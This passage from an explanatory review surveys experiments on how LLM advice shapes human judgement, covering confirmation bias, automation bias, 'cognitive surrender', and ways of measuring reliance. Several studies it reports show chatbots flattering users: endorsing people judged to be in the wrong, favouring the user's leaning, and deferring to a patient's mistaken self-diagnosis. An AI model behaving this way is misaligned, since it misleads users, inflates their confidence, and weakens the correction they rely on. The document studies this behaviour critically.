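If the LLM had drawn the example at random from the true rule, these probabilities would be 1/8 under the narrow rule and 1/1,000 under the other. The odds would rise from 1:1 to 125:1, and the user could be 99 percent sure of the narrow rule. But if the LLM picked the example to match the user's guess, it would have produced something like 8-10-12 under either rule, so the odds should stay at 1:1. The user calculates correctly but doesn't know how the LLM chose the example, a mistake closely related to selection bias.

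They tested this with 557 people and GPT-5.1. The hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. Participants saw 2-4-6 and then two further sets from the LLM but, unlike Wason's participants, could not propose their own. Each time, they guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct.

| How the LLM chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
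|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Without instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The unmodified model had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm. When participants used another version, which praised their thinking but had no instructions about examples, 11.8 percent found the rule.

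The difference between the unmodified model and the random list is large enough to trust, even though about 16 percent of the people who saw random numbers gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent of those who saw confirming examples. If that 16 percent had all dropped out and were counted as failures, the discovery rate for random numbers would still be about 25 percent. The evidence that contradicting people helps them find the rule is weaker, since the difference between 14.1 and 8.4 percent could easily be due to chance. The steep fall in confidence was mostly appropriate, because seven in ten of the people who saw random numbers still had the wrong rule.

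Quarrels, unlike number puzzles, can involve pride and loyalty. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied them in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged each post's writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51 percent of cases.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends, than those who talked to the disapproving one. In two experiments with imagined disputes, the difference in feeling right was larger (2.0 and 1.5 points). Participants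 rated the endorsing replies as better and said they would be more likely to return to the source of those replies.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The disapproving chatbot may therefore have lowered people's opinion of their own conduct as much as the endorsing one raised it. Nobody could check who had been right in the real conflicts, and some participants may have had good reason to feel sure they were right.

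*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans talked with versions of GPT-4o. Some versions validated the participant's view on gun control, some challenged it, and some had no special instructions. The comparison group chatted about dogs and cats. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and 4.0 points more certain, while the challenging one made them 2.3 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity.

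Another of their experiments tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. One-sided facts from a chatbot changed how extreme people's attitudes were, while validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. This fits Batista and Griffiths' account, in which the selection of examples misleads people even without validation. Removing the validation but leaving the one-sided facts would probably make a chatbot less pleasant without making it much safer.

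### Patients who have diagnosed themselves

A user's belief can also lead an LLM to answer incorrectly when it would otherwise have been right. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, turned 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam into consultations, with GPT-4o-Mini playing the patient. In the standard version, the patient described the case fully and neutrally. In the biased version, the patient had settled on a wrong answer, stressed whatever fitted it and played down the rest without omitting it. After three rounds of conversation, the LLM under test chose one of four answers.

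All six LLMs did worse with the biased patient. Accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro (from 72.8 to 65.8 percent), by 8.5 for GPT-4o (from 82.3 to 73.8) and by 39 for GPT-3.5 Turbo (from 64 to 25, no better than guessing). These models date from 2024. The accuracy of o1-mini, a reasoning model from the same period, fell only from 87.2 to 85.1 percent in a separate run, so the large drops may not apply to current systems.

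The answer the patient favoured made up 81 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong answers and 47 percent of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Zuo and colleagues compare these shares with the one-third expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options. That benchmark is too low, because they had the patient favour the most plausible wrong option, which would attract more than a third of the errors even without the patient's suggestion. The drop in accuracy does not depend on this benchmark.

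The simulated patients also held to their diagnosis throughout, which Zuo and colleagues warn may overstate the effect in ordinary consultations. Every biased patient in the simulation was wrong, whereas real patients sometimes diagnose themselves correctly. When they do, a model that leans towards their view will do better than one that ignores it. The net harm depends on how often patients are right, which the simulation did not address.

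### Reading a mixed answer

There is less evidence on how people read an LLM's answers. In a classic experiment that Leung and Urminsky describe, people who saw mixed evidence about capital punishment mostly noticed the data that supported their view and ignored or dismissed the rest. Rathje and colleagues found something similar in how people judge the source of an answer. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

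Selective reading does not seem to cancel the effect of a balanced answer, at least on topics that people don't feel strongly about. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people write a question about how age affects mental abilities, which a chatbot answered either narrowly or with several perspectives. People who received the broader answer were more positive about ageing minds afterwards, with an average rating of 3.98 versus 3.40. If they had absorbed only what they already believed, the two averages should have been about the same. Some readers may still have taken nothing from the other side, since averages don't show how each person responded.

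People may also protect beliefs they got from an AI. *Confirmation bias* reports an experiment in which participants read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched the questions online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. They may have searched for supporting evidence, or the wrong answers may have been ones that web pages tend to support.

### When a chatbot brings people closer together

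If one-sided questions, agreeable answers and selective reading were the strongest influences, consulting an LLM should move people with opposite leanings further apart. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with about 1,500 Americans and 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and how much tax someone owes. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked for about three minutes with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic. The suggested opening message to the chatbot included their leaning.

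The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it narrowed the gap between groups with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. For example, if gifts to a stranger had a standard deviation of $1, and averaged $2.00 among people who lean towards generosity and $0.80 among the others, a change of that size would reduce the gap from $1.20 to $0.98.

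The gap narrowed detectably in ten of the 30 tasks and widened in one. At the lenient threshold used, chance alone would produce about three detectable changes, split between narrowing and widening. When the AI was more sycophantic, the gap narrowed less, but it was still no wider than without a chat. Of 249 specialist researchers who predicted the outcome, 82 percent expected the gap to grow.

Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery, discount it, and learn from whatever information remains. In the tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, which fits the idea that they had learned to discount flattery. But anchoring can also cause convergence, because two people who take the same figure from a chatbot will end up closer together even if the figure is wrong.

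These experiments appear to conflict largely because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that endorses with one that disapproves, and Batista and Griffiths' largest contrast was between a standard LLM and random examples. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with none. Rathje and colleagues in effect did the same by comparing uninstructed GPT-4o with a chat about pets, and they found no significant rise in extremity. An ordinary chatbot's slant thus seems to deprive users of correction that a more balanced source would provide, but not usually to make them more extreme than if they had consulted nothing. This may not hold for matters in which people have a personal stake, since most of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had formed their leaning only minutes earlier.

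A chatbot can also weaken false beliefs if it is designed to. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that dialogues with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which Cheng and colleagues cite as evidence of how persuasive AI can be. The challenging chatbots in Rathje and colleagues' experiments had a similar but smaller effect on political attitudes, but people liked the agreeable chatbots more and preferred to talk to them.

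### Selective adherence and the doctor's first guess

In selective adherence, users' beliefs affect whether they follow advice, but not the advice itself. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this in the Netherlands before LLMs were in common use, and published the results in 2023. In one experiment, 904 members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group. It made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert.

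The pattern did not appear in a later test with 1,345 civil servants. The test took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Their work therefore supports selective adherence among citizens, but not among officials in general.

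Human and algorithmic advice had equal effects, which suggests confirmation bias, since automation bias would have given the algorithm's advice more weight. Cheng and colleagues found a similar result in one of their imagined disputes, where endorsing replies had about the same effect on people's sense of being right whether they were labelled as coming from a human or an AI.

A single decision can be impossible to classify as confirmation bias or automation bias. Suppose a doctor suspects that a patient's chest pain comes from a strained muscle, and an AI system suggests the same. The doctor sends the patient home without looking at the scan, which shows a blood clot in the lung. The doctor may have skipped the scan because the AI agreed (confirmation bias), or might have accepted anything the AI suggested (automation bias).

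Or there may have been no bias. Suppose the doctor and the AI choose between two diagnoses, are each right in 80 percent of such cases and make independent errors. When they agree, they are right in 94 percent of cases. If the AI merely repeated a suspicion in the doctor's prompt, the figure stays at 80 percent.

An experiment could separate these explanations by recording each doctor's diagnosis before any advice appears, as Conlon and Schwardmann did with their participants' leanings. Researchers would randomly give the doctors who first chose "strained muscle" one of two wrong suggestions, "strained muscle" or "heartburn", and randomly label it as coming from an AI or from a colleague. They would mix in cases with correct advice so that doctors did not learn to reject all advice. They would then measure the share of doctors who open the scan. The percentages below are invented to show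 the patterns to look for.

| Explanation | AI agrees | AI disagrees | Colleague agrees | Colleague disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | 40% | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| Automation bias | 40% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Extra trust in an AI only when it agrees | 40% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Counting final diagnoses would be less informative, because a doctor who receives matching advice can keep the wrong diagnosis without having been influenced by the advice. A group with no advice would show how many doctors open the scan anyway. The researchers could also tell some doctors that the adviser had only repeated their first guess, to rule out sensible trust in a second opinion as the explanation. Those doctors should open the scan as often as the group with no advice. If they opened it less often, hearing their own opinion repeated would have reassured them.

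## Automation bias: accepting an output without checking it

A user with no opinion to defend may still accept an AI system's output because accepting is quicker than checking. Psychologists studied this habit in aircraft cockpits long before LLMs existed. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996, when computers were taking over flight tasks such as calculating fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults. *Automation Bias*, a study they first published with colleagues in 1998, used the term for errors that arise when people treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In the study, pilots of highly computerised aircraft flew simulated routes that gave them opportunities to rely on the automation wrongly.

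These errors take two forms. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the LLM reports that job training gets ten more participants in every hundred into work, but the attached evaluation puts the figure at four. The analyst makes a commission error by copying the LLM's figure. If the evaluation covered only graduates and the LLM does not mention this, the analyst makes an omission error by failing to notice it.

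### From the cockpit to the chatbot

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors with 80 students at a desktop flight simulator. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed one button when their aircraft passed a point on a map, and others when gauges entered the red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned them that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map never were. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

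Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Yet they did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the others.

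Skitka concluded that automation bias is unique to automated settings. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it only compared having an automated aid with having none. It did not test a human assistant who made the same announcements and mistakes. People might rely on an attentive colleague just as much.

The idea then spread to other fields. In 2012, Goddard and colleagues reviewed automation bias in software that advises doctors, and in 2022 Passi and Vorvoreanu reviewed about 60 studies of over-reliance on AI. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), which recounts this history, argues that LLMs add a further difficulty because they give advice in many fields in one consistent voice, and a user with no procedure for checking claims in a particular field can do little to assess that advice.

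An LLM's omissions are also harder to spot than a cockpit aid's. In Skitka's simulator, every event the aid failed to announce still showed on a gauge or the map, but nothing in the analyst's draft shows that a study is missing.

### Complacency, trust, offloading and aversion

Complacency is a lapse in monitoring. A pilot who stops scanning the gauges because an automated aid has worked well for an hour is complacent, even if nothing goes wrong. Automation bias affects the pilot's decisions, such as when the pilot follows a wrong instruction from the aid or misses a fault. Complacency often leads to automation bias, and Parasuraman and Manzey argued in a 2010 review that both come from how people divide limited attention.

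People can rely on a system more than their stated trust would suggest. Skitka's students thought the aid announced about 81 percent of events, but it announced 94 percent. By that measure they trusted it too little, yet they still followed two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Self-confidence also affects reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 1992 finding by Lee and Moray that people tend to go along with automation when they trust it more than their own judgment. An analyst with modest trust in the LLM may therefore follow it on statistics but overrule it on the city's politics, where they are more confident in their own judgment.

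Cognitive offloading means delegating a task while continuing to think about it. An analyst who adds up costs with a calculator still chooses what to add and would notice an absurd total. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, contrast this with "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer without evaluating it. They consider surrender a general dependence, broader than the specific errors of automation bias. But their experiments identify surrender by whether people follow an AI's wrong answer, which is a commission error under the older definition of automation bias.

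Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgment. In a 2015 paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. One person can show both tendencies. An analyst might copy an LLM's figures for months, find one embarrassing error, and then refuse to use the tool even for tasks it does well.

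### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a puzzle of this type, a report and its cover cost $11 together, and the report costs $10 more than the cover. Many people think the cover costs $1, but it costs 50 cents. Each participant saw seven such puzzles. Those with access to a chatbot based on GPT-4o could consult it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

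In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0 percent when the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5 percent when it had the wrong one. The last two figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chat. The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The third gave some of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right.

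| Group | Correct without AI | Followed right AI answers | Followed wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Experiment 3, no rewards | 42.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Experiment 3, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

People cite two figures for how often participants accepted wrong answers. The figure of about 80 percent comes from the first experiment alone. The figure of 73.2 percent pools all the experiments and a small extra online sample, totaling 1,372 people and 9,593 trials (a trial is one person answering one puzzle). The pooled figure is lower mainly because it includes the participants who received rewards and feedback.

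Both figures cover only puzzles on which the participant opened the chat. In the first experiment, participants opened it on 52.8 percent of the puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42 percent of all such puzzles.

People who accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot might have been wrong anyway, since more than half of the unaided answers were wrong too. Access to a faulty chatbot, which nobody had to use, lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points over all puzzles. If it affected only the people who opened the chat, their accuracy fell by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). On that assumption, of every 100 times someone opened the faulty chat, the wrong answer was accepted about 80 times, but only about 27 of those answers would otherwise have been right.

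In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised participants' average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, and those who were given more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, quotes Shaw as calling the work a clean demonstration "rather than a complete map of AI use in the wild". Puzzles with one tempting wrong answer are an unusual test because the chatbot's error is often the same as the participant's first thought.

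### The disappearance of "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured whether people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, asking six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always answer wrongly, as it did. Participants could always say that they did not know or leave the answer blank.

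In the first four experiments with AI listed below, participants chose whether to see the AI's answer, and in the last it appeared automatically. In the later experiments, some participants won 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither won nor lost money if they declined to answer.

| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% |
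| 1b | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5 percent without AI to 9.2 percent with it, so some people using AI must have got questions wrong that they would have answered correctly on their own. The second experiment also asked about confidence, which rose on average from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

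Without stakes, participants lost nothing by guessing, and honesty was the only reason to say "I don't know." The paid groups are the better test because their payment rule made answering worthwhile only if the answer was more likely right than wrong. In the third experiment, participants with AI declined 8 percent of the questions, got 16 percent right and got 76 percent wrong. Over six questions, that works out to an average loss of about 36 cents, compared with about 3 cents for participants without AI.

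Money made people slightly more cautious whether or not they had AI, most clearly in the third experiment, but AI had a far larger effect. AI did not also weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, as Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted it would.

### Why people do not check

The most obvious reason to accept an answer without checking it is to save effort. In Shaw and Nave's pooled results, people who enjoy hard thinking, and those who scored higher on a short reasoning test, were less likely to follow wrong answers. This fits the effort explanation, but people who reason well may also find errors more easily. An aid also doesn't always make work feel easier. In Skitka's study, students rated the task as equally difficult with and without an aid, and said they had tried equally hard.

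Checking also takes time. If one figure in 20 is wrong and each takes ten minutes to check, the analyst spends more than three hours for every error found. According to earlier research that Liu and Gao cite, an AI's explanations reduce over-reliance when checking its answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, but can otherwise increase it. Neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues varied the effort needed to check answers, so their experiments cannot show how much that effort matters with chatbots.

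The way LLMs write may also discourage checking. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw says that human experts show uncertainty, qualify their advice and sometimes admit that they have no answer. An AI's text, by contrast, "carries few markers of doubt", so the reader gets no cue to stop and think. This is plausible but largely untested here, because Shaw and Nave's chatbot always presented its wrong answers confidently, with no hesitant version for comparison. Marcoccia and colleagues likewise leave open whether fluent wording, trust or a lower apparent burden of answering explains their results.

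The more errors a tool has made, the more people should check its output. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, with 577 people and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched the tool make one, three or five errors in ten attempts. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

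People therefore noticed the errors, but responded weakly. If the tool kept succeeding at the rates they had seen, each chance was worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. Bids fell by 6 cents while that value fell by 20, although participants may have doubted their own ability to write the instructions. Errors on simple diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on complex ones. The experiment measured willingness to use a tool, not willingness to skip checking. In the labelling experiment by Beck and colleagues, which did measure checking, early errors made no clear difference.

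People who feel that the machine is responsible may also check less. Skitka's students made more errors of both kinds if they agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the tasks. This is a correlation among 39 people, who gave their opinions after the flights. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced over-reliance. None of the generative AI experiments discussed here varied who was responsible for the result.

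Time pressure is the only condition in this list that Shaw and Nave varied directly. Participants with 30 seconds followed wrong answers about as often as those without a limit. The countdown in Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment did not make wrong reversals more common either. But in Shaw and Nave's study, among puzzles on which people had opened the chat and received a wrong answer, the time limit cut the share on which they rejected the answer and then solved the puzzle by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2 percent. Time pressure may reduce people's ability to replace a bad answer more than their willingness to reject it.

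### Does human review make AI use safe?

A common argument for using AI in serious work is that a person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. The argument has three premises: the reviewer looks at the evidence, can detect an error when looking, and is willing to override the system after detecting one. Each step lets some errors through:

share of errors stopped = share examined × share of those detected × share of those overridden

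If each share is 80 percent, review stops only 51 percent of the errors.

Requiring people to check an aid's output is easy, but ensuring that they do so may be hard. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka told some participants that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. Those who had to check still followed an average of 3.31 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither adding the word "Verify" to every instruction nor having a second crew member share the monitoring helped. Teaching participants about the two kinds of error reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed to 2.59 but did not reduce omissions.

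Researchers know less about whether people check a chatbot's answers. Shaw and Nave recorded whether people followed an answer, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people consulted other sources. A person who accepts a wrong answer may not have examined it, or may have examined it and found it convincing.

The second premise depends on the task. More than half of the unaided answers to Shaw and Nave's puzzles were wrong, and people without AI knew only about a quarter of Marcoccia and colleagues' film details. Checking can be easier than solving, but a reviewer who knows little about a subject may have nothing to compare the answer with. Someone who detects an error may still fail to correct it. In Shaw and Nave's pooled results, people rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and then gave another wrong answer in 7.1 percent of cases.

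The film experiments are most informative about people's willingness to override the AI. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, participants got 7 percent of the questions right without money at stake and 14 percent with it. Without AI, both groups got 27 percent right. The money evidently led some people to use knowledge they would otherwise have set aside, but this recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost when the AI's answer was shown.

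The rewards in Shaw and Nave's third experiment had a larger effect, raising the rejection of wrong answers from 20 to 42 percent. The rewarded participants also learned after each puzzle whether they had been right, so they could discover that the chatbot made mistakes. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Few offices can provide such feedback, because nobody there yet knows the right answer.

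More suspicion is not a complete remedy. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people with less favourable attitudes to AI also changed more figures that were already right. They were still more accurate overall, but the suggestions in that experiment contained many errors. With a system that is nearly always right, the same suspicion could easily do more harm than good.

The premises also depend on one another. As a system improves, its errors become rarer, and a reviewer who seldom finds any has less reason to look. Review is still useful, since people in these experiments did stop some errors, and professionals with training and legal duties may stop more. But the share of errors that review stops has to be measured, and can't be inferred from the fact that a person reviewed the output.

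### When accepting an answer is reasonable

Nobody can check everything, and relying on a more accurate source is often sensible. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". In their study, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it solved about 51 percent of the puzzles on average, versus 46 percent for people without it. Skitka's students also gained from their unreliable aid.

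Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design rules out this defence because the AI was almost always wrong. But participants could still have had reason to expect good advice. The researchers chose questions to make the model fail, while participants could judge it only by their experience with AI on other subjects. When the researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Someone used to such models might reasonably trust a model's answer over their own faint memory of a film.

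Even so, an aid's good average performance does not justify ignoring better evidence close at hand. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right. Checking them cannot have been very hard, because students without an aid caught nearly all of the six critical events and followed the moving target about as well as those with one. Students who followed the aid when the gauges contradicted it therefore made an error, even though the aid was useful overall.

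The puzzles allow a similar test. If the cover costs $1, the report costs $11 and the total is $12, so ten seconds of arithmetic shows that $1 is wrong. People who checked this way should have followed right answers far more often than wrong ones. In the first experiment, participants followed right answers 93 percent of the time and wrong ones 80 percent of the time. With rewards and feedback, the rates were 92 and 58 percent, so at least some people could tell the answers apart when they had a reason to try.

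Accepting an output unchecked is therefore a bias only when people fail to adjust their checking to the effort it takes and to what is at stake. An analyst who accepts an LLM's spelling corrections unread is probably using time well. But the same analyst shows automation bias by copying the LLM's estimate unchecked when the council will base its decision on it and the evaluation is open in the next window.

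## Measuring how often AI advice changes a decision

For numerical estimates, the weight of advice measures how far a person's estimate moves toward the advice. Yes-or-no decisions need other measures, and researchers have not settled on a common set. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and found that they used different measures, sometimes for the same idea.

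### What each measure counts

Simple agreement, the share of final decisions that match the AI's, doesn't show whether the AI influenced those decisions. Suppose a caseworker in the imaginary city decides whether applicants qualify for the job-training programme, and is right 80 percent of the time without help. If the LLM is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the two will agree in 74 percent of cases even if the caseworker never sees the LLM's answer.

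The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. It does not distinguish corrected mistakes from new ones. A negative consultation is a case in which wrong advice leads the person to change a correct first judgment to a wrong one. Counting only negative consultations leaves out the mistakes that the AI corrected.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting right advice, but studies vary in how they calculate each. About half the experiments in Raees and Papangelis' review count any final answer that matches a wrong suggestion as over-reliance, even if the person had given the same answer before seeing it. Raees and Papangelis' own formula divides negative consultations by all initial disagreements, including those in which the AI was right. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) divides only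 by the disagreements in which the AI was wrong.

### Why researchers need a judgment made without AI

If a caseworker and an LLM both reject an applicant, the caseworker may have followed the LLM or reached the same conclusion alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) therefore excludes cases in which the person's first judgment, made before seeing the advice, already agrees with it. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recorded a first judgment before showing the advice, as in the judge-adviser system.

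This design has weaknesses. People sometimes change their minds on a second look without any advice, which could have happened in the pathology experiment. AI may also influence the first judgment. Von Felten and colleagues noticed that repeated work with an AI could change people's answers to new cases before they saw its advice on them. And people who have committed to an answer may defend it, so the design may understate how often they would accept advice shown at the start.

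A control group can stand in for the first judgment. Suppose the LLM wrongly recommends rejecting a group of applicants. Caseworkers who do not see the recommendation decide correctly in 80 percent of these cases, and those who see it do so in 56 percent. The advice changed 24 of the 80 percentage points that it could have changed, or 30 percent:

share changed = (accuracy without advice − accuracy with wrong advice) ÷ accuracy without advice

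In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used this method for four of the ten datasets they reanalysed from earlier experiments. The method measures only the net change, so people who move away from the AI's answer offset some of those who move towards it. Small groups also differ by chance. Where the advised group seemed to move away from the AI's answer, Berger and colleagues set the rate to zero, so chance differences away from the answer could no longer cancel chance differences towards it.

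### One set of decisions, several percentages

Suppose the caseworker decides 1,000 cases and is right in 800 without help, and the caseworker's errors are independent of the LLM's. The caseworker abandons 30 percent of correct judgments when the LLM's advice is wrong, corrects 60 percent of wrong judgments when the advice is right, and never changes an answer when the LLM agrees.

If the LLM errs in 10 percent of cases, it gives wrong advice in 100 of the 1,000. The caseworker was initially right in 80 of those and switches to the wrong decision in 24. In the other 900 cases, where the LLM's advice is right, the caseworker was initially wrong in 180 and corrects 108. The caseworker ends up with 800 − 24 + 108 = 884 correct decisions, an accuracy of 88.4 percent.

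If the LLM errs in half the cases, the same caseworker with the same habits changes 120 decisions from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls to 74 percent, below the 80 percent the caseworker would have reached alone.

| Measure | LLM errs in 10% of cases | LLM errs in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement: final decisions that match the LLM's | 87% | 68% |
| Switch rate: disagreements in which the caseworker adopts the LLM's answer | 51% | 36% |
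| Over-reliance, counting every final decision that matches wrong advice | 44% | 44% |
| Over-reliance, counting only cases in which the caseworker was right at first | 30% | 30% |
| Over-reliance, as negative consultations divided by all disagreements | 9% | 24% |
| Under-reliance: disagreements in which the caseworker rejects right advice | 40% | 40% |
| Negative consultations as a share of all decisions | 2.4% | 12% |
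| Final accuracy | 88.4% | 74% |

With the better LLM, the 24 harmed decisions are 2.4 percent of all 1,000 cases, 24 percent of the 100 cases with wrong advice, and 30 percent of the 80 cases in which the advice was wrong and the caseworker had been right. The 2.4 percent measures how much harm the city can expect overall, and the 30 percent measures how easily wrong advice sways this caseworker. A reader who mistakes the 30 percent for the share of all decisions harmed by AI advice will overstate the harm more than twelvefold.

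The switch rate falls from 51 to 36 percent as the LLM gets worse, even though the caseworker is just as easily swayed as before. It falls because fewer of the disagreements involve correct advice, which the caseworker accepts more often than wrong advice. This makes the rate especially misleading here, since the drop might look like growing caution.

### Planted errors

The number of decisions that advice makes worse depends on three rates:

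decisions made worse = cases × AI's error rate × share of those the person had right × share of those overturned

A laboratory study mainly measures the last rate, the person's susceptibility to wrong advice. The experimenter usually sets the AI's error rate, and has a practical reason to set it high, because participants then see more errors in fewer problems. Srinivasan and Thomason gave each participant 30 problems with advice from simulated AI systems that were right 71 or 64 percent of the time. The more accurate system made about nine errors. With a system that erred once in a hundred cases, each participant would have needed about 900 problems to see as many errors.

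Whether advice helps or hurts overall can also depend on the LLM's error rate. The caseworker gains from the LLM's advice as long as the LLM errs in fewer than a third of cases. The advice would therefore lower accuracy in an experiment where the LLM errs in half the cases, but could raise it in an office using a better LLM, even if people responded to the advice in the same way in both settings.

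However, susceptibility may also change with the error rate. In one of Srinivasan and Thomason's tasks, doctors chose among four diagnoses and learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. They accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when they reported high trust in it, and 8 percent when their trust was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, and 40 percent otherwise. These are correlations, but a system that rarely errs will probably earn more trust, and users may then be more likely to accept its few errors.

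A more accurate AI can do less harm even if doctors accept a larger share of its errors. These doctors were right 74 percent of the time without advice. The following estimates assume that the acceptance rates apply to cases the doctor first got right, and that the AI's errors are independent of the doctor's. If the AI errs in 29 percent of cases and doctors accept 8 percent of its errors, its advice would turn about 17 of every 1,000 decisions from right to wrong. If it errs in 3 percent of cases and doctors accept 26 percent of its errors, the number would be about 6.

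Estimating harm in practice therefore requires real-world data, which are scarce. Ibrahim and colleagues used three LLMs to search 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents for cases in which people relied on a system without adequate checks. Such reports document real failures, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many times people used the same systems without an incident.

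Participants in experiments also differ from the professionals whose decisions matter most. According to Raees and Papangelis, 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or online workers, and seven simulated the AI.

### When people and AI make the same mistakes

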